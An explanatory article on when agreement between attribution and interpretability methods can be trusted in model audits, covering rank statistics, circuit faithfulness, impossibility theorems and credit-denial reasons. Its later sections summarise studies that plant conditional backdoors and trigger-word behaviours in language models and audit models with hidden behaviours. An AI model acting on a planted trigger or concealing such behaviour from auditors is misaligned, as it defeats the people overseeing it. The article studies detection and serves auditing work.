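| Depth searched in the other ranking | Chance | Similarity's top 100 found by influence | Influence's top 100 found by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 11% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 34% | 28% |
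| 20,000 | 20% | about 80% | about 65% |

Text similarity and influence therefore agree on more than topic, but most of the documents that each method ranks highest are far down the other's list. For a query about opening a locked door, a document about the project-management method Scrum ranked third by text similarity and 9,772nd by influence. The average also combines very different results, since RBO at $p = 0.99$ showed nearly complete agreement on some queries and none on others.

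### What symmetric statistics hide

The two columns of the table are equal at depth 100 because they count the same shared documents. At greater depths, the influence ranking includes more of similarity's top documents than the similarity ranking includes of influence's. Anders and colleagues tested this difference over the 100 queries and found it significant at nearly every depth. The gap was widest for Qwen3-1.7B, and for Gemma3-1B it closed after about rank 5,000.

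RBO, tau, rho and agreement at equal depths can't detect such a gap, because they give the same value when the two rankings are swapped. Suppose X's top 100 documents are ranked 101 to 200 in Y, while Y's top 100 are scattered over the second half of X. Agreement at depth 100 is zero in both directions, but Y's top 200 contains all of X's top 100, while X's top 200 contains none of Y's top 100.

The asymmetry may come partly from ranking influence by absolute score, which means a document that makes the response less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. Text similarity has no equivalent of a document that makes the response less likely, and it would rank many such documents low if they share few words with the query.

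Anders and colleagues suggest using the asymmetry to save computation: select candidates by text similarity, then rank only those by influence. To support this, they mixed the top 100 documents by similarity with 100 random ones and tested whether influence scores could separate the two groups. The area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the probability that a top document scores higher than a random one, was 0.83. It was 0.63 when they used similarity scores to separate the top 100 documents by influence from random ones.

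The higher figure shows that the candidates are more influential than random documents, but not that they include the most influential ones. Checking that requires measuring what share of the most influential documents are among the candidates, and agreement is weaker in that direction. If the first step keeps the 1,000 most similar documents, it misses 72% of the top 100 by influence. Even if it keeps 20,000, a fifth of the collection, it misses about 35%. The two-step procedure is reasonable for finding documents that are both similar and influential, but an auditor can't use it to rule out an influential document with different wording.

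The result also depends on how well the researchers estimate influence. When they used an estimate that takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian, the overlap in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. Anders and colleagues observe that better estimators agree more with text similarity. This pattern is useful, but agreement with BM25 doesn't test whether an influence method is accurate, because BM25 doesn't use the model's internals. Two models that gave the same response would get identical BM25 rankings, even if they were trained differently.

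### Low correlation with high predictability

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of four types: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks each and scored 1,000 random training documents for every combination. They measured three kinds of agreement:

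- whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another
- how well their rankings correlate, using rho, tau and RBO
- how well one method's scores predict which of two random documents the other method ranks higher

Methods of the same type mostly agreed with each other on the first and third measures. This is partly expected for gradient methods because they approximate the same quantity in different ways, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) shows. Methods of different types agreed much less.

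Schoenegger and Roth report the puzzling result that the correlation between plain gradient methods and one that uses the Hessian is "negligible", but that each predicts the other's pairwise choices well. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the whole ranking, and that researchers who look only at rank correlation may reject a useful substitute.

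Ordinary pairwise agreement can't reach 75% when the rank correlation is zero. The share of random pairs that two methods put in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, so a tau of zero means 50% agreement, the same as chance. If Spearman's rho is zero on a long list, tau can't be above 1/3, so pairwise agreement can't exceed 67%. Schoenegger and Roth report accuracies above 75% for some pairs of methods of the same type.

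The explanation must be their predictor. For each test case, they drew 2,000 pairs of documents and used 1,600 of them to fit a logistic regression with a single weight on the difference between the first method's scores for the two documents. They measured accuracy on the other 400 pairs. A single weight can do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it. If the second method ranks the documents in exactly the opposite order, the fitted weight is negative and the accuracy is 100%.

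Accuracy is therefore usually close to $(1 + |\tau|)/2$, and the sign of the correlation disappears. Suppose tau has one value in half of the test cases and another in the other half:

| Tau in the two halves | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Accuracy of the fitted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 and .5 | .5 | 75% | 75% |
| .5 and −.5 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| −.5 and −.5 | −.5 | 25% | 75% |
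| 0 and 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Either of the middle rows could explain the puzzling result. The formula for the Hessian-based method begins with a minus sign, so a helpful document gets a negative score, while the plain gradient methods give it a positive one. Unless the researchers changed the sign before ranking, the two orders would be roughly opposite. But a consistent reversal should produce a clearly negative average correlation, so "negligible" fits a mixture of positive and negative cases better. The average of $|\tau|$, or a count of the negative weights, would distinguish the two explanations.

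A researcher can fix a consistent reversal by flipping one of the rankings. But if the sign varies between test cases, the method that needs less compute can't replace the one that needs more, because nobody can tell which rankings to flip without running both. The fitted predictor's weight included this information because it was fitted to the other method's choices on the same test case.

The low agreement between types of method didn't depend on this predictor and held across models. Schoenegger and Roth read 60 pairs of result lists to find out why. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Methods based on gradients or internal states sometimes grouped documents by the behaviour they train, and put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff.

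### Comparison with retraining

For groups of documents, researchers can sometimes check a ranking against the real effect of removal. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, fine-tuned an image generator on 60 artistic styles, then repeated the fine-tuning without each of 16 styles in turn. A style's influence on a generated image is the drop in how well the model accounts for that image when the style is missing. They used these results as the reference for three methods on 320 images:

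| Method | Same top style as retraining | Spearman's rho with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, which makes the model unlearn each style | 45.6% | .239 |
| Visual similarity | 33.8% | .117 |
| An earlier method, which makes the model unlearn the generated image | 4.7% | .147 |

A random guess among the 16 styles would find the top one 6.3% of the time. The earlier method does no better, yet it has a higher rho than visual similarity. Murata and colleagues attribute this to agreement in the tail, which can mislead even in a list this short.

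Another reason to use groups is that a single document among thousands has too small an effect to measure. Adding up the scores of single images is risky because their effects interact. When the researchers did this in a second experiment with ten classes of photographs, one method found the top class 71.6% of the time, almost as often as unlearning (72.7%), but another found it 11.8% of the time, close to chance. Retraining took about 207 hours for the ten classes, compared with about two hours for unlearning.

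### Rankings of a model's internal connections

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections between them (edges) that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Activation patching can test either a component or an edge by replacing its signal with the signal from a contrasting input.

GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges, and larger models have many more, so testing each edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, its score is

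$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the contrasting input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Like other gradient scores, it misses effects where the loss is flat at the original input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed EAP-IG, which reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

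Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) both approximate activation patching. In a comparison on six tasks, which one was closer to activation patching depended on the statistic. EAP was closer by Kendall's tau over all the edges, while EAP-IG was closer by Pearson's r, with values above 0.8 on every task. EAP-IG also shared more of its top edges with activation patching than EAP did, but in general only among roughly the first 50.

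Circuits can also be tested without relying on agreement. Hanna and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals on every edge outside it with those from the contrasting input, which in effect removes the whole tail at once. Faithfulness is 1 if the model performs as well as before, and 0 if it does only as well as on the contrasting input. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, so the method with the higher tau was the worse one. Hanna and colleagues attributed this to the many edges that hardly matter for the task.

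### Whether overlap predicts faithfulness

Earlier studies had evaluated such methods by how many components they shared with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. One of these handmade circuits is for sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the handmade circuit's components and found that its faithfulness was 0%. On another task, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. The handmade circuit for the first task is an imperfect standard because it leaves out the model's MLP blocks (the layers between the attention layers), but the result still shows that high overlap doesn't guarantee high faithfulness.

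A single missing edge can make a circuit unfaithful while barely lowering its overlap with another circuit. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At around 250 edges, they overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task requires. Overlap counts every edge equally, so missing one edge out of 250 lowers it by only .004.

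Hanna and colleagues also ran the circuit for each task on the other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap in components had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness. Much of that correlation comes from the easy cases, where circuits share almost no components or almost all of them. At moderate levels, overlap fails to predict faithfulness. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category have a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.20 on the category task.

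A symmetric statistic gives each pair of circuits a single value, so it can't predict two different ones. The researchers therefore tried an asymmetric statistic, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. It reflected that the category circuit is large and covers much of the others, but it overestimated how well some circuits would work on unrelated tasks, so it can't replace running the circuits.

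### Scoring a ranking at every size

Later work has largely adopted this advice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores a ranking of components by the faithfulness of the circuits it produces at many sizes. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit made from the top fraction $k$ of the ranking, its two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

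A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD means they behave like the full model, including its mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining how the model works, which is usually what an auditor wants to do.

CPR and CMD can conflict. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking directly, by repeatedly choosing a random circuit size and adjusting the scores so that a circuit of that size performs well. Their method leads the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Values above 1 are possible because MIB measures how much higher a circuit scores the right answer than a wrong one, and this gap can be larger for a circuit than for the full model. But if $f$ averages 5.6, its average distance from 1 is at least 4.6, so the same circuits would have a very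 poor CMD.

CPR also gives little weight to the head. Circuits that contain between half and all of the components account for half of the integral, and those with less than 1% account for under 1% of it. Arora and colleagues point out that a random order scores about 0.25 because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. This is another form of the forced overlap of short lists. Arora and colleagues propose a measure, compactness, that uses a logarithmic scale for size. If sizes run from 0.1% to 100%, circuits with up to 1% of the components then carry a third of the weight.

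They also compared the component rankings themselves, computing Spearman's rho separately for each kind of component. The weaker gradient methods agreed with their own method on attention heads but clearly disagreed with it on MLP blocks, while direct interventions gave rankings close to theirs. Splitting a long list by component type can therefore show where methods disagree, whereas a single coefficient would understate the disagreement.

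### Small effects that approximations miss

Tiny errors matter more in longer lists. In the task about Mary and John, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name is 3.80 on the original sentences and 0.03 on the contrasting ones. If EAP missed an effect of 0.0001 on each of the 32,491 edges, the missed effects would total about 3.2 if they all had the same sign, which is most of the 3.77 difference. If their signs were random, they would typically total about 0.02. The faithfulness test can distinguish these two cases, while comparing rankings cannot.

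On this task, the circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those found by activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8. At least half of the shortfall from 1 therefore came from edges that the approximations ranked too low, rather than from effects spread too widely for any small circuit to capture.

Activation patching misses some effects too, because it tests one edge at a time. On the task of naming a word's category, a version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and activation patching did not. Hanna and colleagues caution that the circuit may have done so well because it left out components that normally hurt performance. Another possible reason is that components can compensate for each other. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses one such case, attention self-repair,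 where the rest of an attention layer compensates for a missing part. It changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of removing several parts together. A method corrected this way might agree less with activation patching and still describe the model better.

The choice of contrasting prompt also affects the ranking, much as the choice of baseline does for Integrated Gradients. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which different contrasting prompts for the same task led to different circuits. The paper's method ranks components without contrasting prompts, using patterns in the gradients that persist across rephrasings of the prompt. On GPT-2 small, the method's top ten attention heads for the task about Mary and John all belong to the handmade circuit.

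They also test their rankings by intervention, but in the opposite direction from Hanna and colleagues. They replace the signals of the top components, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how quickly performance falls. If a model has backup components, the two tests can give different results for the same circuit. The circuit may be able to do the task on its own, yet the model may perform almost as well without it.

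## Does agreement justify trust?

Hanna and colleagues could test circuits on the model itself. Auditors often have only the agreement between two methods to go on. The argument for trusting a finding that both methods produce has four premises:

- Both methods aim to measure the same quantity.
- Their errors are largely independent.
- They agree more than unrelated rankings would.
- The agreement statistic covers the part of the ranking at issue.

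If all four conditions hold, the shared finding is probably true of the model. The argument also depends on each method doing better than guessing. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods requires assuming that most of them are close to the truth, and that they can't verify this assumption.

### The same quantity

When two methods define importance differently, it can be unclear what their agreement confirms. If masking and Integrated Gradients both rank "great" first, the masking result is about deleting the word, while the Integrated Gradients result is about moving from a baseline to the input. This difference can make the agreement more reassuring if the auditor only wants to know whether "great" mattered in some sense, because the finding doesn't depend on one definition. The agreement doesn't help if both methods measure something other than what the auditor is asking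 about.

Whether a method works can depend on which quantity it takes the gradient of. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted a conditional backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so they knew which training examples had caused the behaviour. One method ranked training examples by how similar their gradients were to the gradient for the model's response. The area under the ROC curve was 0.45, slightly worse than a random ranking, when the gradient came from the loss on the whole response, and 0.73 when it came from the margin of the model's answer. Two methods that both used the loss on the whole response could therefore agree closely and both miss the examples that caused the behaviour.

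### Independent errors

Suppose two methods each pick the top feature from ten candidates, each is right 70% of the time, and every wrong candidate is equally likely. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time, and both pick the same wrong feature 1% of the time ($.3^2/9$). When they agree, they are therefore right 98% of the time (.49/.50).

Now suppose the second method copies the first method's answer half the time. Both are then right in $.5(.70) + .5(.49) = 59.5\%$ of cases and share a wrong answer in $.5(.30) + .5(.01) = 15.5\%$, so a shared answer is right 79% of the time.

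| How often the second method copies the first | How often they agree | Probability that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 98% |
| Half the time | 75% | 79% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

In this example, the methods with the highest rate of agreement give the least reason for trust. But an auditor can't infer copying from frequent agreement, because accurate methods also agree often. Two independent methods that are each right about 86.5% of the time would also agree in 75% of cases, and their shared answers would be right over 99% of the time.

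How much a shared answer can be trusted also depends on how wrong answers are distributed and how accurate each method is. If every wrong answer is the same feature, a shared answer is right only 84% of the time (.49/.58), even if the methods err independently. If each method is right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing, a shared answer is also right 10% of the time.

DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP come close to the case where one method always copies the other. Deep-SHAP runs DeepLIFT with several baselines and averages the results, so with a single baseline the two methods are the same. That is probably why they matched perfectly on the LSTM that Jukić and colleagues trained, where their correlations with the other two methods were also the same to within .01. If both disagreed with Integrated Gradients, counting them as a two-to-one majority would be a mistake.

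On DistilBERT, Pearson's r between the same two methods was only .30 to .51. Researchers therefore can't measure the overlap between two methods once and assume it holds in other cases, because it also depends on the model and the settings.

Researchers can identify some of the overlaps mathematically in advance. Sarpong and Commey list several known equivalences. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes the output's score backwards through the network) gives the same result as Gradient × Input on certain simple networks.

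Methods that aren't equivalent can still make the same error. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that they knew what each feature did. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all had a mean squared error of 0.175 on this network, while a sampling version of SHAP had an error of 0.055. Lee and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' shared result to the cancellation, which sets the gradients inside the network to zero, so both the cancelled feature and the one that cancels it get a score of zero. If that score is an error, comparing the three gradient methods with each other would not have revealed it, though zero is arguably a reasonable score for a feature whose effect has been cancelled.

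Methods that call the same software routine can also share its errors. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a widely used library, applied a normalisation step of DeepLIFT in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced DeepLIFT's error on one of their networks from 62.9 to zero.

Agreement is still evidence, but it is stronger evidence between a gradient method and a method that masks features, each with its own code, than between two gradient methods.

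### Chance and coverage

Agreement above chance can still come from the data instead of the model, as with the ranking that Biccari and colleagues computed without the model. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of poultry disease detectors, warns that a persistent but spurious feature, such as a constant background artefact, may produce high agreement between methods. It also notes that agreement scores usually don't test whether the consensus exceeds chance.

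When the methods agree that the detector relies on background noise, their agreement is misleading only if the detector actually ignores the noise. If it does rely on the noise, the methods are right and the model needs fixing. An auditor can partly guard against misleading agreement by comparing each method with a ranking based on the data alone, and giving weight only to agreement beyond what that ranking explains.

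Coverage is easier to check. In the seven-word example about *Rashomon*, agreement at depth 1 supports the claim that "great" mattered most, but it isn't evidence about how much the film title mattered. Most rankings also use absolute scores, so methods can agree on the order and still disagree on the direction of an effect.

### Agreement as a test of quality

*Order in the Court* rejects agreement as a way to evaluate methods. It argues that a ranking may capture only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings could be equally faithful. If two words together indicate that one sentence contradicts another, it isn't clear which word should rank higher. If agreement were treated as a test, the low correlations would imply that at most one of the methods was close to the ideal. Neely and colleagues argue that unless the true ranking is known, rank correlation shows only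 whether two rankings are similar. They still consider agreement informative about how methods behave in practice. For example, the average tau between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP was only 0.28, so researchers can't assume that two approximations to SHAP are interchangeable.

Jukić and colleagues agree that the practice is "far from an ideal way of evaluating faithfulness". They defend it because every alternative has drawbacks too, and they argue that agreement adds credibility when researchers use it along with other tests.

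These positions conflict less than they seem to. Several rankings may be faithful, so a method's disagreement with another is a poor reason to reject it, but agreement between independent methods can still be evidence. Jukić and colleagues are right that such evidence can add up, but only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. Their own averages include closely related methods: two of their six pairs consist of a method and its SHAP variant, the kind of pair that Neely and colleagues left out. On the LSTM trained on film reviews, the average tau is 0.47 with those two pairs and about 0.29 without them.

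### Training a model to produce agreement

Developers can also train models so that attribution methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the training objective that grows when two attribution methods disagree. The penalty combines Spearman's rho and Pearson's r between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets its weight relative to prediction error. They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each.

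On California housing data, the two methods ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement also improved between methods that were not part of the objective. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%. Accuracy on an electricity dataset fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

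Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the networks might have learned to produce uninformative explanations that happened to agree. To check, they added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one appeared among a method's top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, a random feature made the top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement, compared with over 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to under 1%.

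Ranking the random features last is good evidence that the explanations haven't completely broken down. It doesn't show that the real features are in the right order, since a method could shuffle all of them and still pass the test.

They also tested whether the networks had become more linear. On a linear model, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input give identical scores if they share a baseline, so greater linearity would be an innocent explanation for greater agreement. The networks did become more linear as $\lambda$ increased. But weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks about as linear but barely increased agreement, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

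A network trained this way may be easier to explain. But its high agreement is weaker evidence that the methods are right than the same agreement in an ordinary network, because training would raise agreement either way. It also isn't evidence about the original network, which is a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves write that better consensus doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable, and they treat disagreement as something developers can adjust.

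### A model that misleads every method in a class

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole class of methods can agree on a score that is useless for predicting what happens if a feature changes slightly. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and two properties define it:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, $\sum_j a_j = F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(X)]$.
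- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

The key result is that, for any behaviour near the input and any feature score, there is a model with that behaviour for which every complete and linear method returns that score.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature has a value of 1, the baseline is 0, and the output equals the feature for all values near 1. A small increase in the feature then always raises the output. Further away, the function can bend so that the output at the baseline is any number we like. Completeness forces the score to be $F(1) - F(0)$, or $1 - F(0)$, whatever the method:

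| Output at the baseline | Score from every complete method | Effect of a small increase in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | The output rises |
| 1 | 0 | The output rises |
| 3 | −2 | The output rises |

Linearity extends this to models with many features, because the function can depend on this feature alone. Each score correctly measures the change from the baseline. But we can't infer from a score of −2 that raising the feature would lower the output, or from a score of 0 that the feature makes no difference.

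Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of hypothesis testing. Suppose a user sees only the score and must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature. Two models with opposite behaviour can have the same score, so the user must treat them alike. If the user is right about one with probability $q$, they are right about the other with probability at most $1 - q$. In the worst case, sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

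The theorem requires continuous features, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models flexible enough to contain these bent functions, as neural networks are. Under these conditions there is no guarantee for the worst case, but the methods can still perform well on typical models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images all the methods performed close to random guessing.

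The theorem matters for the argument from agreement because it describes errors that are not independent. When SHAP is wrong about a model of this kind, Integrated Gradients is wrong in the same way, and adding a third complete and linear method would not help. The plain gradient is 1 in every row of the table, so comparing it with SHAP could at least raise suspicion. In the models constructed for the proof, all complete and linear methods agree about the feature in question, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

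Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, the user changes that feature many times and checks the output. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, their formula implies that five random queries within a range of .05 have a 92% chance of detecting an effect of .01. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features at once.

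### Agreement compared with interventions

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared agreement between methods with the results of interventions on the same features. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of a language model, GPT-2 small, into many mostly inactive features as it read film reviews. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a review's sentiment from these features, and used three methods to score 116 features by their contribution to the probe's prediction. Spearman correlations between the methods' rankings ranged from .42 to .80.

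To measure the features' actual effects, they increased each one inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The correlations with these effects were much lower:

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .28 | −.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | .28 | −.05 |
| Gradient × Input | .20 | −.03 |

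Only the two values of .28 differed significantly from zero. With a linear probe, the three methods gave identical scores, as they mathematically must, but those scores correlated with the effects at only .26 for size and −.05 for direction. The probe's raw weights had a much higher correlation for direction, .41.

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they have found the features with real effects. The result supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, because the methods explained the probe while the interventions tested GPT-2. The methods may have described the probe correctly, and the probe may rely on different features from those that drive GPT-2's word choice. The shared ranking would still be a poor guide for an auditor who wants to know about the language model.

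Different intervention tests can also favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common tests. Two of them apply to a set of words that an explanation selects. Sufficiency measures how well the model's prediction holds up when only those words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when they are deleted.

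Suppose a model gives "great, not boring" a 90% probability of being positive, and one explanation selects "great" while another selects "not". The probabilities for the shortened texts might be:

| Selected word | Probability with only that word | Probability without that word |
|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 80% ("not boring") |
| not | 50% | 40% ("great, boring") |

Sufficiency ranks "great" higher because that word alone preserves the prediction, while comprehensiveness ranks "not" higher because deleting it disrupts the prediction more. Both tests correctly measure the model's behaviour, but they measure different aspects of it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test therefore needs a justification based on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. In the United States, for example, a lender has to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision,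 and this purpose can rule out some tests but not others.

Interventions still have an important advantage over agreement because, once the auditor has specified the question, the result depends on how the model behaves and not on whether two methods share a flaw.

### Planted causes

Planting a cause gives researchers a partly known answer. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, then measured the share of each method's attribution that fell on the trigger. They tested two versions of the model, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks:

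| Method | More reliable trigger | Less reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one feature at a time | 1.00 | .08 |
| SHAP by sampling | .67 | .06 |
| LIME | .37 | .02 |
| KernelSHAP | .14 | .01 |
| Integrated Gradients | .04 | −.01 |

Measuring agreement could not have ranked the methods this way, and a majority vote would have given masking only one vote in five. But the test suits masking unusually well, because Lee and colleagues trained the model to make its behaviour depend on the presence of a single word, and masking measures exactly what happens when a word is missing. In the second column, the same methods placed at most 8% of their attribution on the trigger, which shows how much the result depends on the training.

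Xie and Al-Moubayed used a milder version of the idea, editing sentences. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP's scores separated the changed features from randomly chosen ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of .79. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the area was .52, about the same as guessing. A method that identifies an added cause may therefore still fail to identify a missing one.

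Success with one planted cause also may not carry over to another. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) added a small pattern to the corner of 1% of the images in a training set and gave those images the wrong label. A method that compares the model's internal representations was among the best at ranking the responsible images near the top. But a method of this type averaged an area under the curve of only .58 on the conditional backdoor in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, with large differences between training runs.

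Even when researchers know the trigger, they may not know which internal parts carry out the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French when a trigger appears. In the late layers, a feature can have a high attribution because it helps produce French words, without controlling the backdoor. Several gradient methods could agree on such a feature, and researchers would need to intervene on it to find that it doesn't cause the switch to French.

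The most serious doubt about planted causes is whether they resemble natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and investigated them by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short function with parameters called "max" and "min" and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

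Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, with or without three tools that read the model's internal activity. Earlier studies had found that such tools helped uncover planted behaviours, but the agent predicted no better with any of them than it did from the transcript alone. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces, such as a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it is connected to the behaviour.

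These tools describe internal activity and don't rank features, so the result doesn't transfer directly to attribution methods. It does suggest that planted causes can make a method look more useful than it is. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, auditing success depended heavily on how the developers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

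### What disagreement proves

When two methods make incompatible claims about the same quantity, at most one is right, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which, if either. In the example with ten candidates, two independent methods that are each right 70% of the time disagree in half of all cases. In those cases, each method has a 42% chance of being right, and there is a 16% chance that both are wrong.

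KernelSHAP and the sampling version of SHAP estimate the same values, but they put 14% and 67% of the attribution, respectively, on the more reliable trigger. Although Lee and colleagues averaged the two methods over different numbers of prompts, the gap is too large for both to be accurate. Someone with only the two rankings would know at least one method had failed, but not that the larger figure was closer to the truth.

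## Choosing a statistic for an audit

An auditor usually compares two rankings to support a particular claim about a model, and the claim determines which differences matter. Four common claims call for four different comparisons:

| Claim | What to compare | Depth | Reference points | If agreement is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are the main reasons for the decision | Overlap of the top factors that counted against the person | The number of reasons given, often four | Chance level and rerun agreement | Take more samples, then compare the baselines |
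| This feature plays no material part | The feature's own rank and score under each method | No cutoff | Spread of its score over reruns, and the smallest effect that would matter | Test the feature directly on the model |
| A cheap method can replace a costly one | Share of the costly method's top $k$ in the cheap method's top $K$ | $k$ from the use, $K$ from the budget | Chance level and the costly method's reruns | Raise $K$ or keep the costly method |
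| The model's reasons have not changed since the last audit | Old and new model, with the same method and inputs | The same as in the last audit | Reruns on each model | Test the features that moved |

High agreement doesn't prove any of these claims, because two methods can share an error.

### The main reasons for a decision

American lenders have to make the first of these claims when they turn down an applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to send an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or explains the applicant's right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

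This makes the notice a top-k list with a $k$ of about four. However, a lender can't cut every list after the fourth factor, because the commentary also forbids leaving out any principal reason. If five factors mattered about equally, a list of four would omit one. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender's system scored, even if an applicant can't see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

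The usual practice of ranking features by absolute score is wrong for these notices because it can put a factor that helped the applicant, such as a high income, at the top. An auditor should first remove the factors that favoured approval and then compare the rankings of the rest.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for six factors, the pass mark is 150, and an applicant scores 87:

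| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from those who just passed | Shortfall from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 15 | 33 | 35 | 18 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 24 | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 12 | 20 | 26 | 8 | 14 |
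| Income | 25 | 31 | 40 | 6 | 15 |

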